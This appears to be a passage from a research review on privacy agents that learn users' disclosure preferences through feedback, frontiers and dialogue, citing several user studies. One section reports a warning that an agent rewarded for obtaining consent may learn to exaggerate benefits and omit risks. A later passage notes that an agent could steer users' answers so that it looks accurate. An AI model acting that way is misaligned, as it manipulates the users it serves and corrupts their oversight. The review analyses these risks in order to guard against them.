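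2. **Get feedback.** The user weighs benefit against risk and responds. The feedback f can be explicit, such as a refusal, or implicit, such as rewording a request to make it less specific.
3. **Update the model.** The agent revises its beliefs about the user's reward function.
4. **Act.** The agent takes the action with the highest expected reward. It returns to the first step only when the context is new, or when the stakes are high and it is unsure.

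An action a(d, p) uses some data d and processes it in some way p, so reading old conversations once and storing them in a permanent profile are different actions. The paper writes the update in the third step as follows, with H again standing for the history of interactions:

P(R_user | H, f) ∝ P(f | R_user, C) × P(R_user | H)

The last term is the probability the agent assigned to a reward function before the feedback. The term before it is the probability that a user with that function would give that feedback. The agent multiplies the two for every candidate function and rescales the products to add up to 1.

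In the paper's example, a user wants a restaurant for an anniversary dinner. The agent offers to search their past conversations for restaurants they have mentioned, but the user declines and asks for popular places. When the same user later wants a quick lunch, the agent doesn't search the conversations or ask to.

As an invented example, suppose the agent assigns equal probability to the user's trade-off weight being 0.5 or 2.5, and searching the conversations has a benefit of 3 and a risk of 2. The search scores 2 for a user with the lower weight and −2 for a user with the higher weight. In the choice model used for permission decisions, with k = 1, these users would refuse 12% and 88% of the time, respectively. After one refusal, the agent therefore assigns 88% probability to the higher weight. For lunch, where the benefit is only 1, the search then has an expected score of about −3.5,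 so the agent doesn't do it.

Now suppose the user wants to find the restaurant where they once had an allergic reaction, a benefit of 6. The search scores 5 for one kind of user and 1 for the other, so an agent that followed only the expected-reward rule would read the conversations. That would be wrong for someone with a rule against reopening old conversations. A reward function can represent such a rule, but an agent using Bayes' rule can't learn a reward function that it didn't consider at the start.

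### The privacy-utility frontier

Zhang and colleagues describe the last step as moving along the privacy-utility Pareto frontier. An option is on this frontier if no other option offers more benefit without more risk, or less risk without less benefit. The next table gives invented values for the anniversary dinner.

| What the agent uses | Benefit | Risk | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular restaurants only | 2 | 0 | Yes |
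| The user's public posts | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| The last month of conversations | 4.5 | 2 | Yes |
| All past conversations | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| All past conversations, shared with a booking company | 6 | 5 | No |

Given these estimates, choosing the last option would be a mistake whatever weight the user puts on risk, because the option above it is just as useful and less risky. Anyone who accepts the estimates can spot this mistake without knowing the user's preferences, which matter for choosing among the other four options. If the score is benefit minus w times risk, the agent should search all past conversations for a user whose w is below 1, search public posts if w is between 1 and 2, and use the popular list if w is above 2.

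Searching the last month of conversations is not the best option at any weight w. For it to score higher than searching the public posts, w must be below 0.5, and at those weights searching everything scores higher still. An agent that relied on a single weight would therefore never suggest this option, but a real user might well choose it, for example because they feel that conversations that recent are acceptable to search. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing users several options from the frontier instead of a yes-or-no question, which would solve this problem.

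The agent also needs to estimate the benefit before anyone has seen the recommendation. Zhang and colleagues think language models may be able to do this and point out that users often can't. Showing the user both recommendations would reveal the benefit, but the agent would have to read the conversations first.

### Three designs that cover parts of the loop

*Privacy-Enhanced AI Assistants Based on Dialogues and Case Similarity* (Zhan, Sarkadi and Such, 2023) tests how well an assistant can decide after a very short dialogue. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) studies how people want to discuss a mismatch with an agent. *Designing Reflective Thinking-Based Contextual Privacy Policy for Mobile Applications* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents Conflect, a phone app designed to make people think about data collection while it happens.

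| Design | Whose responses | What they did | Did the system learn their preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy assistant | 1,739 survey respondents | Answered a survey for an earlier study | Yes |
| Alignment dialogues | 13 people in two focus groups | Discussed scripted dialogues about diet and exercise | No |
| Conflect | 48 phone users | Completed tasks in apps with two kinds of privacy notice | No |

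### Two opening questions

The privacy assistant separates the dialogue from the decision. Its dialogue part opens with two questions: with whom would you share your banking details, and with whom would you share your music? These were the most and least sensitive types of data. The decision part then looks for earlier users who gave similar answers. If the assistant knows N of the new user's preferences, and another user matches O of them exactly and L more in the closest comparable situation, the paper's formula for their similarity simplifies to

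(O + L) / N

With N = 4, O = 2 and L = 1, the similarity is 0.75.

When a request arrives, the assistant looks for the same situation among the user's own preferences, then among those of the five most similar users. If it finds none, it uses the most similar situation, weighting the recipient at 50%, the data type at 30% and everything else at 20%. If the best match scores below 0.6, the assistant takes a majority vote of the user's closest case and those of the five similar users. A user can therefore trace a decision to a particular case or vote, though it may have come from another user.

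The researchers tested this on the smart-home survey by Abdi and colleagues, which also supplied data for ARIEL. They treated about a tenth of the respondents as new users and repeated the test with ten random splits. In this test, accuracy depended much more on which questions the assistant asked than on how many. The assistant was right 83.5% of the time after the two opening questions, and 73.2% of the time when the questions concerned two random types of data instead. Having the user review every decision raised accuracy only to 85.1%. Each user would have had to review about 168 decisions to prevent about three errors.

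The two questions take more effort than they seem to, because each asks the user to consider up to 15 recipients. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish over-sharing from over-withholding, and the only baseline without learning chose at random. People refused 65% of requests in ARIEL's sample from the same survey, so always refusing might have been about as accurate as the neural network in the comparison, which was right 68.0% of the time.

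The main gap is that nobody talked to the assistant. The test used survey answers in place of the user's replies, so it couldn't show whether people would get tired, misunderstand a question or change their minds because of one.

### Talking about a mismatch

Chen and colleagues studied agents that help people change their behaviour, such as exercise coaches. They distinguish mismatches between the agent's help and what the user wants, between the agent's model of the user and the user's view of themselves, and between the user's behaviour and how they would like to behave. An agent can also give the right help by accident, with a wrong model of the user. This happened in the absence example, where the agent and user both chose "medical appointment" despite very different weights. A conversation about reasons might reveal the difference before it led to a bad disclosure.

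The focus groups met online and compared scripted dialogues for six situations, such as a user skipping exercise because of rain. Participants objected to wording that made them feel judged, guilty or punished, and wanted the agent to show empathy, suggest alternatives and explain its advice. They also disliked sudden questions about their values. One dialogue ended with the agent asking whether convenience was important to the user, and a participant couldn't see why the app needed to know.

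Answers to such questions would be valuable to a privacy agent because they could apply to many situations. Chen and colleagues don't know whether the topic, the timing or the abrupt change of subject caused the reaction. The study had 13 participants with an average age of 26 and included no privacy scenarios, so it can suggest problems but can't show how common they are. It does support asking about a concrete disclosure first and general values later.

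Participants often asked why the system couldn't learn from their behaviour. This led Chen and colleagues to conjecture a trade-off between privacy, correctness and effort. Users want an agent that behaves correctly, doesn't track them and doesn't ask many questions, but an agent that neither tracks nor asks has little to learn from. The researchers did not test whether people see this trade-off.

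The privacy assistant is fairly accurate after two questions, which seems to avoid the trade-off. But it also needs the preferences of more than 1,500 other people, so those people bear much of the effort and loss of privacy. The conjecture applies most strongly to unusual preferences, because an agent can learn them only from the person who has them.

### Notices meant to prompt reflection

To design Conflect, Zhang, Tao and colleagues held three workshops with ten specialists in fields such as privacy and interface design. The specialists ranked five ways of prompting reflection. They put concrete scenarios of what could go wrong first and guided conversation last, though their rankings agreed only moderately. Conflect therefore shows short notices instead of holding a dialogue. An icon at the side of the screen signals that an app is handling sensitive data. Tapping it shows a summary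 of the data practice for three seconds and a possible risk for five. Another tap shows the relevant passage of the privacy policy.

The 48 participants, all in China, used both Conflect and an earlier kind of notice that displays policy text beside the relevant part of the screen. They did tasks such as booking a flight, then filled in questionnaires and took a quiz on the apps' data practices. With Conflect, they reported less habitual behaviour (p = .003) and better understanding (p = .048), and they did better on the quiz (p = .026). Although Conflect was designed to encourage reflection, their scores for reflection and critical reflection did not differ significantly. The six measures of workload did not differ significantly either.

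The researchers had told participants to read every notice in full, so the study doesn't show how many people would tap the icon at home. In interviews, some participants said they changed what they disclosed, for example by entering false details. Others became more cautious but carried on. One said awareness was not very helpful because they couldn't change how the app behaved.

Conflect would be a useful first step in the loop, since people who misunderstand a data practice give feedback that doesn't reflect their preferences. But it mostly describes risks, and a user also needs to know what the disclosure would achieve.

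### When questions become tiring

If an agent explains every choice, Zhang and colleagues expect "negotiation fatigue", in which users ignore its questions or agree to everything. They suggest limiting when the agent asks and using quiet notifications for low-risk requests.

*PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea with an add-on for agents that browse the web. It hides less sensitive data by default and offers a control that the user can ignore. For highly sensitive data, it pauses the agent until the user chooses "Allow" or "Deny". Fourteen people compared it with a version that only notified them and one that did neither. They perceived less privacy risk with the full version and reported no more mental effort. This is encouraging, but 14 people are too few to rule out a modest increase in effort, and one laboratory visit can't show how they would feel after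 a month of pauses.

An agent that asks fewer questions also has to recognise what is sensitive, because it won't ask the user about anything it misses. PrivWeb's detector was right 75.4% of the time on average, although it made no errors in the tests on addresses, locations, demographic details and health information.

An agent can also ask fewer questions if it asks better ones. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) describes a method that chooses an answer for a user after the user makes a few comparisons. The gains with simulated users also appeared with real people in tests on food and images, but the paper did not cover disclosure.

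The frontier suggests that the agent should ask the user only when the answer could change what it does, rather than whenever it is uncertain. Suppose the agent knows only that the weight lies between 1.2 and 1.8. Every weight in that range selects the public posts, so it doesn't need to ask about the dinner. If the weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the agent knows it more precisely but has a reason to ask, because the answer could change its choice.

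### How an explanation can move the answer

The agent that asks for permission usually also writes the explanation. Zhang and colleagues warn that if developers reward an agent for completing tasks or obtaining consent, it may learn to exaggerate benefits and leave out risks. Even in their own restaurant example, the agent promises a much more personal recommendation for an important occasion but doesn't mention any risks or say whether it will keep what it finds, though it is supposed to explain both in the first step of their loop.

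Chen and colleagues hoped that open conversation would make manipulation less likely than covert learning from behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026 preprint) gives reason to doubt that openness is enough. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. On UK policy questions, AI systems shifted people's agreement by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, and those who had talked with an AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked with a professional fundraiser.

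The AI's advantage seemed to come from how much information it gave. When the researchers limited an AI to human typing speed and message length, its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had extra coaching. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

The results from Hackenburg and colleagues count against assuming that a longer, more factual explanation leaves the decision to the user. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7% of a chatbot's claims passed an accuracy test, and it still persuaded people. But Hackenburg and colleagues did not study privacy, and they instructed the systems to persuade, so we can't infer from the size of the effects how much an agent that tries to explain a disclosure neutrally would influence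 its user.

It is unclear whether an agent's knowledge of its user makes the problem worse. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects.

The AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up five to ten months later. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months afterward. A user who was talked into disclosing information might similarly return to their earlier preference, but the recipient would still have the information.

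Zhang and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for describing the data flow accurately, whether or not the user agrees, and having a second model flag manipulative wording. This should reduce false claims and pressure, but not the influence of a long list of true benefits. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing an intent to persuade reduces persuasion, which could help when a company gains from the user's consent. An agent meant to be neutral has no intent to persuade that it could disclose, so a short fixed format that gives one benefit and one risk may protect its user better.

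The agent's update should also take the wording into account. In the formula, the user's response depends only on the reward function and the context. If m is the message the agent sent, the first term should be

P(f | R_user, C, m)

Suppose that in the restaurant example an enthusiastic message adds 2 to the score of agreeing. A user with a weight of 0.5 would then agree 98% of the time, and one with a weight of 2.5 would agree 50% of the time. After a "yes", the agent should be 66% sure that the weight is 0.5, but it will be 88% sure if it ignores the effect of its own wording. Developers could measure how much wording matters by randomly varying whether the message mentions the benefit or the risk first.

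### The record that learning creates

An agent's record of its user's privacy preferences shows what they want to hide. A rule against mentioning one particular clinic, for example, reveals that the clinic matters. The agent's explanations can also reveal private information. Zhang and colleagues imagine an agent that recommends sharing activity data with a health app and gives the user's searches for diabetes products as the reason. That explanation would reveal a probable illness to anyone who saw the screen. The researchers suggest naming only the type of data, such as "location history", but a vaguer explanation makes it harder for the user to judge the risk.

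Like Freiberger, they recommend keeping the preference model on the user's device. If developers need to learn from many users, they could combine the models without collecting the underlying data, and add random noise to limit what anyone can infer about one person. Keeping data on the device is not always easy. PrivWeb runs its language model locally, but Conflect sends text from the user's screen to a model in the cloud. The Conflect study excluded banking, finance and password apps for this reason, although people may need the most help with these apps.

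Conversation has an advantage over tracking because users know what they have told the agent and can decline to answer, whereas a log of their behaviour may support inferences they never thought of. An agent could also keep only a conclusion that the user has confirmed, such as "don't search old conversations for restaurants", and delete the exchange that led to it.

### Turning the conversation into a check

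A "yes" lets an agent proceed but shows little about whether it understood the user. As with interviews, a test needs predictions made in advance. None of the designs described here includes this step with a live user, but it would not be difficult to add:

1. **Commit.** Before asking, the agent records how likely it thinks the user is to choose each option, in a log that it can't edit.
2. **Ask.** A fixed template presents the options, and the user answers without seeing the prediction.
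3. **Compare.** The log stores the answer and any disagreement. The user then sees the prediction and can explain why it was wrong.
4. **Test again.** The agent revises its model and predicts later choices that it did not use for the revision.

The order matters because people who see the agent's choice first may accept it, as many people did with drafts that contained leaks. The privacy assistant's reviews have this weakness, since the user reviews a decision the assistant has already made. The offline test couldn't detect the problem because the answers already existed.

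The template matters because an agent that words its own questions could steer the user towards the answer it predicted, and this manipulation would make it look more faithful to the user's choices.

A simple way to score a prediction is (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of a refusal and y is 1 if the user refuses and 0 otherwise. An agent that predicts an 88% chance of refusal scores 0.014 if the user refuses and 0.774 if the user agrees, and lower scores are better. A correctly predicted refusal counts as much as a correctly predicted "yes". An agent that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. The agent should also score better than a forecast based on the share of all users who refuse such requests.

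After a disagreement, the most useful follow-up question may be what would have changed the user's answer. If the user who declined the restaurant search says that searching only the last month would have been fine, the agent probably underestimated the risk of searching everything. If they say they would agree in an emergency, they seem to be weighing benefit against risk. If they say nothing would change their mind, they probably have a rule. These answers are stated preferences, and reflecting on the question may have helped create them, as it can with general values. So the agent should treat each explanation as a hypothesis and test it against the user's later choices.

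The agent should also pick at random some decisions it would normally make alone, record a prediction for each, and ask the user before acting. This can catch confident mistakes, which questions about uncertain cases would miss. If 30 such questions produce no disagreement, the 95% upper limit on the agent's error rate for these decisions is about 10%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 questions with no disagreement, or most of a year at one a day, and the user's preferences may change in that time. Most of these questions should probably be about irreversible disclosures, with a looser limit accepted for the rest.
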